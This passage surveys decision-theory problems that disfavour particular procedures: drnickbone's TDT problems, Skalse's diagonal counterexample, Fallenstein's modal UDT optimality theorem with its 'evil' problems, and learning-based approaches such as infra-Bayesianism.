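The draw can also include programs that don't run TDT. Let q be the chance that the simulated agent runs TDT, and r the chance that she runs some other procedure that takes one box. A TDT agent calculates:

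One box: (q + r) × $1,000,000

Both boxes: r × $1,000,000 + $1,000

She takes one box if q is more than one in a thousand. A CDT agent takes both and averages $1,000 more than she does, even if Omega's announcement doesn't mention TDT.

### Favourite and unlucky numbers

TDT agents can do better in Problem 2 if each TDT program computes a favourite number from its source code, in a way that gives half of them 1 and the other half 2, and always takes the box with that number. If the simulated program's favourite is 1, its probability of taking each of the other nine boxes is zero, and Omega breaks the tie by putting the prize in box 2. If its favourite is 2, the prize goes in box 1. A TDT agent therefore wins whenever her favourite differs from the simulated program's, which is half the time. This raises her expected winnings from $100,000 to $500,000, and a CDT agent who doesn't know the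 simulated program's favourite can't do any better.

Omega can block this by putting the prize in the box that TDT programs, as a group, take least often. If half of them take box 1 and half take box 2, boxes 3 to 10 tie at zero and the prize goes in box 3, which every CDT agent takes and no TDT agent does. The TDT agents then have to go back to choosing at random.

Slight changes in what the simulated program sees greatly affect how often a TDT agent wins. In one variant, Omega picks a TDT program and simulates it many times, each time showing it the code of another randomly chosen TDT program. Omega then shows the real agent the code of the program it simulated. drnickbone's solution gives each program an unlucky number from 1 to 10, again computed from its code. An agent takes the box with the unlucky number of whichever program she sees, but if that number is also her own, she takes one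 of the other boxes with a tiny probability ε. Each simulated program then takes its own unlucky box with probability (1 − ε)/10, slightly less often than any other box. The prize is therefore always in that box, and a TDT agent wins with probability 1 − ε/10, while CDT wins with certainty. Under other versions of the rules, the best strategies that drnickbone found won 10%, 50% or about 91% of the time. What TDT earns in Problem 2 therefore can't be determined without specifying exactly what the simulated agents know.

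drnickbone also considered having TDT agents refuse to be beaten. In Problem 1 they would take both boxes, so box B would be empty and everyone would get $1,000. The idea is that a procedure that never falls behind a rival might spread faster, which could serve its users' goals in the long run. But each TDT agent gives up $999,000 to deprive a CDT agent of $1,000,000. A commenter replied that if holding a rival back is worth that much to her, she can do it, and if it isn't, she should take the larger sum even though it helps the rival more. Either way, she is choosing by what she values, and falling behind someone isn't a mistake in itself.

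### Giving each procedure its own version

Another option is to change the comparison instead of the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to compare Fiona's result in "act differently from Fiona" with Carl's in "act differently from Carl". Suppose the game has two buttons and pays $1,000 to anyone who presses a different one from the named agent's copy. If neither player can be less predictable than their copy, Fiona gets nothing in her version and Carl gets nothing in his. They tie, which seems right, since neither has chosen worse than the other.

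The same method is easy to apply to Problem 1. If Omega simulates a CDT agent, the simulated agent takes both boxes and box B is empty. Everyone then takes both boxes and gets $1,000. (As before, this assumes that the CDT agent doesn't suspect that she is the simulation.)

| | Omega simulates TDT | Omega simulates CDT |
|---|---|---|
| TDT | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

When each procedure faces the version that simulates it, TDT earns $1,000,000 and CDT earns $1,000. But when both face the same version, CDT earns $1,000 more than TDT in one version and the same amount in the other, so CDT dominates TDT over this pair of problems. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* constructed Newcomb's Apology to offset Newcomb's Revenge, and adding it to the class was enough. Adding the second version is not enough here, because the procedures also have to be compared each in the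 version that simulates it, instead of both in the same version.

*Identity and quining in UDT* (2015) describes the same pattern with UDT and a rival called XDT. The post calls Problem 1 the "anti-Newcomb problem". When the predictor simulates UDT, a UDT agent gets $1,000,000 and an XDT agent gets $1,000 more. The post traces UDT's loss to how a UDT agent uses her own source code to work out which parts of the world her decision affects. A commenter expected XDT to also get the million when the predictor simulates XDT, since a million is more than a thousand. The reply was that nobody can get more than $1,000 in that version.

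A causal decision theorist has no reason to accept the matched comparison. When each agent faces a simulation of her own procedure, Problem 1 becomes Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, so the comparison favours TDT only if Newcomb's problem is a fair test. The comparison can show people who already think it is fair that Problem 1 gives them no new reason to prefer CDT.

The repair gives no result for Problem 2, because CDT has no stable answer in its own version. Suppose a CDT agent knows the probabilities with which agents like her take each box. She can then work out where the prize is, so she takes that box for certain. But then it isn't the box such agents are least likely to take, so the prize must be somewhere else. The same contradiction arises for any set of probabilities. drnickbone went back and forth between several answers, including choosing at random, always taking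 box 1 and getting stuck in a loop. Unless someone adds a rule to CDT for such cases, it has no payoff to compare with TDT's $100,000.

It isn't clear what the matching version of the coin-toss problem would be. The original already names both procedures, and it could be adapted in at least three ways.

| How to build each procedure's version | TDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two names | $500,000 | $501,000 |
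| Write CDT wherever the original has TDT | $500,000 | $1,000 |
| Always simulate the procedure under test | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Because the coin is fair, swapping the names changes nothing, and CDT keeps its $1,000 lead. Each of the other two methods gives TDT a large lead. In Fiona's game, all three methods would give Carl the same version, since the game names only one procedure. Anyone who wanted a general method would have to specify which features of a problem belong to the procedure it disfavours and which are part of the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares don't specify this, and claim only that they haven't managed to construct an "intuitively fair" dilemma in which FDT loses.

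### Banning simulations of a named procedure

It would be simpler to exclude these problems. One reader of *Problematic Problems for TDT* proposed calling a problem unfair if it simulates a specific decision theory rather than whichever agent faces it. The ban has to be worded carefully, because when a TDT agent faces Newcomb's problem, a predictor who works by simulation also simulates TDT. But if a different agent faced the problem, Newcomb's predictor would simulate that agent, while Omega in these problems would still simulate TDT.

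The same reader saw a further difficulty. Omega might run a computation equivalent to TDT without the name "TDT" appearing anywhere in its program. A ban on the name would miss this, and a ban on everything equivalent to TDT requires a way to recognise equivalence. No algorithm can tell, for every pair of programs, whether they always return the same output. The reader still hoped that for most problems it would be easy to see whether someone was implicitly favouring one theory over another. (Later work restated drnickbone's problems in provability logic, where questions of equivalence have exact answers.)

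drnickbone's last variant of Problem 2 shows how far a problem can go without naming anyone. Omega simulates agents drawn from its best projections of the future and puts the prize in the box they are least likely to take. If most future agents run TDT, this is Problem 2 again, and a CDT agent today can take box 1 and win. If they mostly run something else, the same rules may disfavour that procedure instead. Someone replied that if TDT spreads because it is the best theory by some standard, then Omega has in effect simulated the best theory by that standard and put the money where it doesn't look. That is a fair description, but it relies on a fact about the population. The rules of the game don't reveal which procedure they disfavour, so a ban that examines only the rules can't catch it.

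Under another test, suggested by a commenter, a problem is fair if each act would earn the agent the same amount whether she chose it in her usual way or by tossing a coin that Omega can predict perfectly. Newcomb's problem passes, as long as the predictor treats a predictable coin like any other way of choosing. Problem 1 fails if we use the functional decision theorist's table, since taking both boxes earns $1,001,000 for someone who does so because of a coin toss and $1,000 for someone who runs TDT. The test doesn't mention any procedure by name, so it avoids the trouble with disguised simulations. But the commenter soon noticed that it goes wrong in the prisoner's dilemma, where the other player's choice can depend on how the agent reasons. An agent who cooperates because of a coin toss no longer reasons as her twin does, so she can't count on her twin to cooperate. The test would therefore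 exclude both Problem 1 and the twin dilemma, which functional decision theorists regard as one of their clearest successes.

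## Two boxes that defeat any given procedure

drnickbone's problems mostly target TDT, so one might hope that some other procedure has no such weak spot. Joar Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gave a recipe that works against any procedure. Call the procedure XDT. The agent sees a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box, and she may take either but not both. Whoever set up the boxes left the opaque one empty if XDT permits taking it in this very problem, and otherwise put $2,000 in it. The agent knows this rule. Skalse calls the problem DP(XDT).

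He uses the word "permits" for XDT because some procedures allow more than one act, for instance when two acts tie. He assumes that XDT permits at least one act, which leaves three cases.

1. XDT permits only the transparent box. The opaque box then holds $2,000. An XDT agent gets $1,000, and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000.
2. XDT permits only the opaque box, which is therefore empty. An XDT agent gets nothing, and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.
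3. XDT permits either box. The opaque box is again empty. An XDT agent gets $1,000 or nothing, and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.

So whatever XDT permits, there is a rival procedure, YDT, whose users never get less than XDT's users in DP(XDT) and can get more.

Case 3 also covers randomising. If XDT makes its users take the opaque box with probability p, they average (1 − p) × $1,000, which is p × $1,000 less than YDT's users get. XDT might instead leave p up to the agent. A user who sets p to zero then does as well as anyone, but another user can follow XDT just as faithfully and leave with nothing. Following XDT is therefore not enough to guarantee the best result. (Skalse's own example of a user who does as well as anyone always takes the opaque box and finds $2,000 in it, but by his rule that box would be empty.)

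The obvious repair is a procedure XDT+ that follows XDT everywhere except in DP(XDT), where it takes whichever box holds more. No procedure does better than XDT+ in DP(XDT). But XDT+ loses in DP(XDT+), where the contents of the opaque box depend on what XDT+ permits. Patching XDT+ in the same way creates another procedure, which loses in a problem of its own. Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every real number works in the same way. It uses the list to construct a real number that differs from every entry, and if that number is added to the list, the same method constructs another.

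This method, the diagonal construction, also works without Skalse's boxes. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) applies it to an agent who is unsure what she will do. She must take one of n boxes. A predictor who knows her beliefs puts the prize in the lowest-numbered box that she thinks she has at most a 1/n chance of taking. There must be such a box, because the n probabilities add up to 1. She can work out where the prize is, yet she thinks she has at least a 1 − 1/n chance (99% for 100 boxes) of taking a different box. Hoang concludes that always making the best choice can't be an algorithm, only a property that an algorithm sometimes has.

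Skalse's diagonal problems stop a procedure from dominating every rival, but it can still dominate some of them. In this respect Skalse's proof is weaker than the proof from direct rewards, which showed that no procedure dominates any rival that a mind reader can tell apart from it. Suppose YDT differs from XDT only in eating the doubtful mushroom. The two earn the same in DP(XDT) and in DP(YDT), and XDT does better with the mushroom, so XDT dominates YDT over those three problems.

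### What FDT and CDT agents earn

In DP(FDT), an FDT agent compares the possible outputs of her decision function:

Transparent box: $1,000

Opaque box: $0

Opaque box with probability p: (1 − p) × $1,000

She takes the transparent box, so the opaque box holds $2,000, and she can work that out. But as in transparent Newcomb, knowing this doesn't change her choice, because she thinks the opaque box would have been empty if she had taken it.

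CDT and EDT agents take the opaque box and leave with $2,000, twice what the FDT agent gets, because their choices have no bearing on what FDT permits.

CDT has more trouble with its own version of the problem. Let q be a CDT agent's credence that the opaque box is full. She can't affect its contents, so she values it at q × $2,000 and compares that with $1,000. The choices CDT permits depend on q, so the rule for filling the box has to specify whose beliefs it uses. Skalse's rule therefore includes the agent's prior beliefs.

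| Credence that the opaque box is full | CDT permits | Opaque box holds | CDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above ½ | Only the opaque box | Nothing | $0 |
| Below ½ | Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Exactly ½ | Either box | Nothing | $0 or $1,000 |

If an agent in the top row works out that the box is empty, she lowers q and moves to the middle row. There she works out that the box is full, raises q and moves back to the top row.

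In other unstable problems, a CDT agent can settle into indifference. In Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory, Death perfectly predicts whether a traveller will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and waits for her in that city. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing costs $1,000. CDT recommends fleeing if she expects to stay, and staying if she expects to flee. Under a method Joyce proposed, she settles on a 50.05% credence that she will stay, which leaves her indifferent and with no reason to revise her beliefs. But in DP(CDT), indifference means that CDT permits both boxes, which guarantees that the opaque box is empty. An agent who notices this drops q to zero, and the cycle starts again.

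She could also give up after some number of rounds and act on whatever q she has reached. If she stops in the top row, she takes an empty box and leaves the $1,000 beside it. If she stops in the middle row, she gets $1,000. In either case, an FDT agent who knows where she stopped gets $1,000 more than she does. So neither procedure dominates the other over a class that contains DP(FDT) and this version of DP(CDT). According to Solomon's *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, it remains open how causalists should respond to unstable problems in general.

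An EDT agent in DP(EDT) takes the transparent box if she treats her act as evidence of what EDT permits. If she already knows what it permits, her act gives her no further evidence about the opaque box, and she goes through the same cycle as the CDT agent.

### What the construction assumes

Skalse says that setting up DP(XDT) requires only that someone can compute XDT's output, which must be possible if anyone can use XDT. But XDT has to return an answer to a problem whose description mentions that answer. Such a description can be written, since a program can refer to its own text, as a quine does, but XDT may not be able to return an answer. If XDT reruns the calculation that filled the box to determine what is in it, and that calculation runs XDT on the same problem, neither will finish. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the same loop for two agents who each try to run the other's computation.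 The FDT agent above avoids it by considering what would follow from each possible answer, without first finding out which one she will give.

Some theories give no answer. Ratificationism, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed, permits an act only if it still looks best once the agent knows that she will perform it. When a causal version of ratificationism faces the boxes designed to defeat it, neither act passes, because learning that she will take one box makes the other look better. Skalse sets such theories aside as unsatisfactory. Read literally, his rule puts $2,000 in the opaque box if a theory permits nothing, and someone else can take it. But if a program never stops, the person filling the boxes may wait forever to learn what it permits, since no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. A deadline would solve this: the opaque box would get $2,000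 if XDT hadn't permitted taking it by then.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a related problem, the "Simplified Adversarial Offer". A safe option pays ½ for certain, and a risky option pays 1 if the agent's own program takes the safe option in this problem and 0 otherwise. The payoffs are Skalse's divided by 2,000, but the rule always refers to the agent who is choosing. Suppose she chooses deterministically, knows every logical truth, including what her program will return, and always takes the option that pays more. If she knows that her program will return the safe option, the risky one pays 1, so she takes it. If she knows that it will return the risky option, that option pays 0, so she takes the safe one. In both cases what she supposedly knew is false, so no agent can meet all these conditions.

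The same contradiction undermines Yudkowsky's argument that Gloria, who knows what each choice pays, never does worse than anyone else in problems where everyone who makes the same choice gets the same payoff. DP(Gloria) is such a problem, since each box pays the same amount to whoever takes it. But whichever box Gloria takes, the other would have paid more. So she can't both know the payoffs and always make the best choice in a class of problems that includes DP(Gloria).

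### Why the usual exclusions fail

DP(XDT) doesn't directly reward or punish anyone for using a procedure. Someone could fill the boxes on Monday and let any stranger choose on Tuesday, without asking how the stranger thinks. The payoff depends only on which box the agent takes in this dilemma, and her beliefs about the rule are accurate, so the problem meets Yudkowsky and Soares's stated condition for fairness. It is even action-determined in Yudkowsky's older sense, because what XDT permits is a fact about the outside world and the only fact about the agent that matters is her act.

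The usual complaints about Newcomb's problem don't apply either. Nobody has to forecast what the visitor will do. A critic could say that computing XDT's answer amounts to predicting XDT's users, but the same calculation determines what goes in the boxes for everyone else. Joyce's defence of Rachel, that Irene had better options, doesn't work in DP(XDT), where everyone has the same opportunities. A CDT agent who takes the empty box in DP(CDT) can't say there was no money for her to take, because the $1,000 was in plain view.

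Skalse accepts that the problem might still be unfair, but says that anyone who thinks so needs to give a principle that excludes it. A ban on rules that mention a particular procedure would exclude it, but the ban would also have to cover disguised equivalents of those rules, as with the problems that simulate TDT.

A more promising principle comes from the philosopher Haim Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*. He imagined a man named Adam who can take one box or two, each holding $10. Mr. Z., whom Adam trusts completely, promises him a $100 bonus if he chooses irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, but taking it to get the bonus would be rational, so Adam wouldn't get the bonus. The same is true of taking both. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because if that were rational, it wouldn't earn the bonus either, and taking both boxes would pay more.

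Gaifman's solution is that an agent's reasons for an act may refer to the act but not to her choosing it, except where she means the choice as a signal to someone else. So Adam must leave the promise out of his deliberation, and he takes both boxes for $20. Lewis had argued that nobody could carry out a similar promise about EDT, but Gaifman thinks Mr. Z.'s promise is coherent and that Adam merely can't use it. Someone who took one box on a whim would get the bonus.

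Applied to DP(XDT), this principle would stop XDT agents from reasoning about how the opaque box got its contents, since that depends on their own way of choosing. Adam can ignore the promise and still know what his boxes hold, but an XDT agent who ignores the rule knows nothing about the opaque box. If XDT recommends gambling on it, she gets nothing. Under the principle, everyone else can still use the rule, take the better box and earn more than she does. The principle may be a guide to how XDT agents should deliberate, but it is no reason to leave the problem out of a comparison of earnings.

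Hoang discusses a stricter condition that would exclude such problems, under which the environment's response to an act can't depend on the policy behind it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, meets this condition. It always maximises its expected reward, and Hoang's theorem doesn't apply to it because nothing in its environment can respond to the probability it assigns to choosing an act. The condition excludes each procedure's own diagonal problem, but it also excludes Newcomb's problem, where the predictor responds to the agent's policy. Hoang thinks the condition is unrealistic for an agent that is part of the world, because others in the world can study it.

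### Whether the two agents face the same problem

An XDT agent and a YDT agent may not face the same problem, even if they stand before the same boxes. Schwarz argues that who ends up richer is relevant only if everyone faces the same choice. Skalse defines three ways two situations can be the same.

- They are *physically equivalent* if they have the same possible states and acts, the acts have the same consequences, and the outcomes have the same utilities.
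- They are *experientially equivalent* if the agents observe the same things before choosing.
- They are *epistemically equivalent* if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition.

XDT and YDT agents in DP(XDT) are in physically and experientially equivalent situations. But if each knows which procedure she uses, their situations aren't epistemically equivalent. Suppose XDT permits only the transparent box. A YDT agent who has worked this out is sure the opaque box is full, whichever box she takes. An XDT agent who treats her act as evidence of what XDT permits thinks the opaque box is empty if she takes it.

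Taken literally, epistemic equivalence would exclude almost every comparison between procedures. An FDT agent and a CDT agent who each know which procedure they use disagree about the proposition "I use FDT", even when they are only deciding whether to eat a mushroom. The definition is more useful if it covers only beliefs that are relevant to the payoffs.

Even so, it excludes some comparisons in Newcomb's problem, as Skalse points out. An EDT or FDT agent who knows that she will take one box is 99% sure that the opaque box is full, while a CDT agent who knows that he will take both is 99% sure that it is empty. Anyone who dismisses FDT's loss in DP(FDT) because the agents have different beliefs must also dismiss its win in Newcomb's problem.

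Skalse adds that if the agents can't predict their own choices, they might be in the same epistemic state in Newcomb's problem. But this also brings back his own problem. Suppose neither agent knows which procedure she uses or what XDT permits, and both have the same credence that the opaque box is full. An agent who does the opposite of what XDT permits can still earn more. Requiring epistemic equivalence therefore excludes both comparisons if the agents know themselves well enough, and otherwise excludes neither.

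### Choosing correctly and earning less

The remaining reply is that XDT chooses correctly in DP(XDT) even though YDT earns more, just as buying a lottery ticket can be a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Skalse notes that the analogy is imperfect, because the buyer doesn't know which ticket will win, but the agent in DP(XDT) has information that settles what is in the opaque box. He thinks a better argument is that XDT ought to permit only the transparent box, because its users then get $1,000, whereas they get nothing if it permits only the opaque box.

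But YDT surely isn't wrong to take the opaque box when it holds $2,000. The rational choice when facing the same two boxes would then depend on which procedure the agent already follows. Skalse finds this peculiar and suspects it means that the agents face different problems. It is less peculiar to functional decision theorists, who already think that whether to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma depends on whether the other player reasons the same way. Causal decision theorists will answer that taking the opaque box wouldn't make the $2,000 disappear, so an FDT agent who leaves it behind makes a mistake. Either way, XDT earns less than YDT, so it doesn't dominate YDT even if it has a good reason for earning less.

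One can also stop requiring that a procedure earn the most in every problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, call this requirement "not a realistic desideratum", because a problem can always pay agents for using a rival procedure, and they cite Skalse's paper in support. Skalse's case supports them better than the reason they give, because it still holds when direct rewards are excluded. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider it much more damaging for an agent to voluntarily lose money when she could have walked away without losing anything.

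Their "Adversarial Offer" shows CDT doing this. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys, he loses 25 cents on average:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

The seller left at most one box empty, so before choosing, the buyer must think at least one box is at least ½ likely to be full. Under CDT, buying that box has an expected value of at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he should buy it. An EDT agent declines both boxes and keeps its money.

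By this standard, an FDT agent does nothing wrong in DP(FDT), because she gets the $1,000 she could have been sure of. A CDT agent who acts while q is above ½ in DP(CDT) gives up a certain $1,000 for an empty box.

An agent can even learn to meet this standard without working out what her own program will do. Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent who faces the Simplified Adversarial Offer repeatedly. In each round, she estimates what she will earn and considers rules of thumb, each of which specifies an option and a payoff for taking it. The researchers require that her estimates not exceed her earnings on average in the long run. She may keep rejecting a rule whose stated payoff is higher than her estimate only if her tests show that following the rule earns less than stated.

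The rule "take the safe option and expect ½" always yields the expected ½, so she can reject it only a finite number of times. After that, she always expects at least ½, and her average earnings must match her expectations. The risky option gives her nothing whenever she takes it, so she must take the safe one in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. With Skalse's payoffs, she would learn to take the $1,000.

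## Formal classes of problems in which an optimal procedure exists

Skalse's proof starts with a procedure and builds a problem that defeats it. If the problem is fixed first, there may still be a version of a procedure that does as well in it as anything could. In 2014 Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proved a theorem of this kind, replacing the word "fair" with an exact mathematical condition.

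### Provability logic

Fallenstein's agents reason by looking for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs can be coded as numbers, so PA can prove facts about what a program returns. It can also prove facts about what PA proves. Provability logic adds the symbol □ to ordinary "and", "not" and "if", where □X means "PA proves X". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* notes that "provable" has a single clear meaning here, unlike "necessary" or "known".

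Löb's theorem is that Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if PA proves X, then X is true" only when it also proves X. If X is a contradiction, this means that PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

A sentence in this logic can also refer to itself. *A primer on provability logic* explains that if a sentence refers to itself only inside □, its definition has a solution, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. This removes one of the doubts about Skalse's boxes, namely whether a procedure returns any answer to a problem that refers to that answer.

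The approach grew out of work on the prisoner's dilemma. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that read each other's source code and cooperate if they can prove certain things about each other. These programs don't need identical code to cooperate, and they never cooperate with a program that defects. Vladimir Slepnev then used the same logic to write a version of UDT that became known as modal UDT.

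### Extensional problems

In Fallenstein's framework, a decision problem is a list of formulas with a blank for the agent's act. Each formula states when the agent gets a particular outcome. A decision procedure is a similar list with a blank for the problem, and its formulas state when the agent takes each act. The procedure may mention the problem only inside the provability operator □, so an agent can prove things about its problem but can't run it. This restriction prevents an endless loop in which the procedure and the problem each need the other's result first, and it gives every procedure a definite outcome in every problem.

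A problem is extensional if any two agents who take the same act get the same outcome. If a and b stand for what two agents do, and P(a) and P(b) for what they get, the condition is

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

The problem is *provably* extensional if provability logic proves this formula. This is easy to check when the problem only runs the agent's program and pays according to the result. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is provably extensional because the predictor runs the program once to fill the box and the program runs again to choose, so all agents that make the same choice get the same amount.

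Suppose a game pays an agent $1,000 if PA proves that the agent presses Left. One agent always presses Left, and another presses Left if and only if PA is consistent. PA is consistent, so both press Left, but PA can't prove that the second one does. Only the first gets the money, so the game isn't extensional.

### How modal UDT searches

Modal UDT ranks the outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best, it goes through the acts in order, looks for a proof of "if I take this act, I get this outcome", and takes the first act for which it finds one. If no act has such a proof, it moves to the next outcome, and if every search fails, it takes the first act on its list. No real computer could carry out this search because it covers proofs of any length, but Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares also proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

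In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the search runs as follows.

1. The best conceivable outcome is $1,001,000. The agent looks for a proof of "if I take one box, I get $1,001,000". One-boxers get $1,000,000, so this can be true only if the agent doesn't take one box. But finding the proof would make it take one box, and PA would have proved something false. So there is no such proof.
2. The agent looks for a proof of "if I take both boxes, I get $1,001,000". This too can be true only if the agent doesn't take both, and finding the proof would make it take both. So there is no such proof either.
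3. Next comes $1,000,000. "If I take one box, I get $1,000,000" follows from the rules, so the agent takes one box.

The first two steps matter because, in logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. An agent that could prove it wouldn't take both boxes could therefore also prove that taking both would earn any amount, whether a fortune or nothing. Modal UDT avoids this problem because acting on such a proof would make its conclusion false. Some other proof-searching agents need an explicit rule for the same protection, which is to take any action they prove they won't take. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen shows that for a class of simple agents this rule, known as "playing chicken with the universe", is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic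 Settings*, use the term "counterpossibles" for the underlying questions, which are about what would follow from something logically impossible.

### The optimality theorem

By Fallenstein's theorem, for every provably extensional decision problem there is a true statement φ, expressible in provability logic, such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any decision procedure can get in that problem when it searches for proofs from PA together with φ.

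1. Because the problem is extensional, each act i leads to one outcome f(i), whoever takes it. No agent can do better than the best of these outcomes.
2. Let φ be the statement that lists the true f(i) for every act.
3. With φ, modal UDT can prove that the best act leads to the best available outcome. The search therefore stops there, if it hasn't stopped already.
4. If it stopped earlier, it had proved that some act leads to an outcome at least as good, and it takes that act. Everything it proves follows from true axioms, so it really does get that outcome.

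This makes Yudkowsky's argument about Gloria precise, but it has the same weakness. The argument assumed that Gloria knew the payoff of each choice, and φ simply gives modal UDT that information. Some such help is necessary even in problems that aren't designed to defeat any agent. Suppose a prize is in the left box if PA is consistent and in the right box otherwise. An agent that lists Left first and uses PA alone misses the prize, because PA can't prove its own consistency.

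*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* makes the extra assumption φ look less like a way of giving modal UDT the answer. It proves that modal UDT does at least as well as any given rival in a provably extensional problem if modal UDT's axioms are strong enough to prove what the rival does there and what it gets. It also reports a simplification by Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff, in which φ need not mention the problem. One can instead assume that PA is consistent, then that PA plus this assumption is consistent, and so on. Each variable-free statement in provability logic is settled at some step in this sequence. What each act yields is therefore settled after enough steps, and remains settled at every later step.

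For any finite class of provably extensional problems, some rung is high enough for all of them, and the version of modal UDT at that rung gets the best possible outcome in every problem in the class. It therefore dominates every procedure that gets less than the best outcome in at least one of them.

### "Evil" problems

The result doesn't extend to the class of all provably extensional problems. Fallenstein showed this with a formal version of drnickbone's idea, called an "evil" problem. For any procedure T, the problem computes what T does in this same problem, then gives the second-best outcome to agents who do the same as T and the best outcome to everyone else. The result about self-reference guarantees that one can write such a problem down.

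Let T be modal UDT with PA alone, and suppose the agent can take the left or the right box. The box that T takes holds $1,000 and the other holds $2,000. PA can prove that T gets $1,000 whichever box it takes. T can't find a proof of "if I take Left, I get $2,000", because the statement could be true only if T doesn't take Left, and finding a proof would make T take Left. It can't find a proof of the same statement about Right for the same reason. T then proves "if I take Left, I get $1,000" and takes Left. The $2,000 is in the right box, and any other agent can take it.

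PA can't prove that T takes Left, because it would have to prove that T's first two searches fail. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof that a search fails also proves that the theory being searched is consistent. Modal UDT with PA and the first two rungs of the ladder can prove that T takes Left. That version takes Right and gets $2,000, but there is an evil problem for it too.

The evil problem meets the theorem's condition, since each box pays the same amount no matter who takes it. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem allows φ to depend on the problem, whereas the evil problem is built for a φ that has already been chosen. For every extensional problem, some version of modal UDT does as well as possible, but no single version does so in all of them.

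One reader argued that the evil problem is a computational trick. To benefit from it, the rival must work out what T does, which means thinking for longer than T. We shouldn't expect a UDT agent with ten years to think to match a CDT agent with eleven. If someone told T what the rival does, T could do equally well. This argument is a good reason not to blame T, and it fits the improved theorem, in which modal UDT matches any rival that it can predict. But T still earns less, and the definition of dominance doesn't take thinking time into account.

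The verdict also depends on what one compares T with. *Third-person counterfactuals* points out that the optimality theorem compares an agent with other agents, not with the same agent acting differently. Functional decision theorists measure an agent's shortfall by the second comparison. By that measure, T's shortfall in its evil problem is zero, because the right box would have held $1,000 if T had returned Right.

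### Predicting an agent by proof

The theorem depends on extensionality more than one might expect. Patrick LaVictoire described two simple games in which someone predicts the agent by proof instead of running its program. The first pays if PA proves that the agent presses Left, and the second pays if PA proves that it presses Right. "Always press Left" wins the first game and "always press Right" wins the second, but no procedure in Fallenstein's framework wins both.

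1. A procedure can mention its problem only inside □.
2. If PA were inconsistent, every statement of the form □X would be true. The procedure would then have no way to tell the two games apart, and would press the same button in both. PA can prove this.
3. Suppose that PA proved that the procedure presses Left in the first game and Right in the second. PA could then conclude that it is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

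Neither game's definition mentions a procedure or anyone's output except the player's. Even so, no procedure is optimal for both of these fixed problems, whereas any finite set of extensional problems has an optimal procedure.

Löb's theorem causes a further difficulty when a problem's payoffs depend on what PA proves about the agent. Suppose that Right always pays $5, and Left pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take Left, in which case Left pays nothing. An agent that always takes Left gets $10, but modal UDT with PA alone takes Right and gets $5.

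1. Suppose that PA proves C. Then PA also proves that taking Left pays nothing.
2. Suppose too that the agent takes Left. It can easily prove that Right pays $5, so its search must have stopped at a proof that Left pays $10 or $5.
3. PA would then have proved both that Left pays nothing and that it pays something. The only way for both to hold is that the agent doesn't take Left, so PA proves that it doesn't.
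4. Steps 1 to 3 show, within PA, that if PA proves C, then C is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.
5. So PA proves that taking Left pays nothing. The agent can't really take Left, since by C PA would then have proved a falsehood, and it takes Right for $5.

The agent's reasoning contains no false step, but its belief that Left yields nothing is true only because it doesn't take Left. Stronger axioms don't remove the general difficulty. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers a version of modal UDT that uses stronger axioms at each stage of its search. It finds that an agent that always takes the same act can still do better than this version when the environment predicts agents by proving what they will do.

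### Agents that learn

Modal UDT starts with a complete description of its problem, as most decision theory does. In a comment on *Formalising decision theory is hard*, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that this approach separates learning about the world from deciding what to do, then ignores the learning. Kosoy prefers to study an agent that faces the same problem many times, and to ask whether its average payoff approaches the best possible.

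In Newcomb's problem, an agent that learns by trial and error finds that it earns far more when it takes one box. Kosoy notes that almost any reasonable learning algorithm ends up taking one box, though one might have expected them to behave like CDT.

Trial and error fails in "counterfactual mugging". A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she gives it $10,000 if and only if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. A policy of paying averages ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, while refusing averages $0. But on heads, paying looks like a loss of $100, and the reward comes only in rounds where the agent had nothing to decide.

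Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism partly for environments that are too complicated for a learner to describe fully. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained why such environments are unavoidable. An agent has to work with many hypotheses at once, so each must be simpler than the agent, and none can contain a complete model of it. But a world with a good predictor contains such a model. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses therefore describe only part of the world, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case among the possibilities they allow. Kosoy said in the interview that this "basically solves all the paradoxes".

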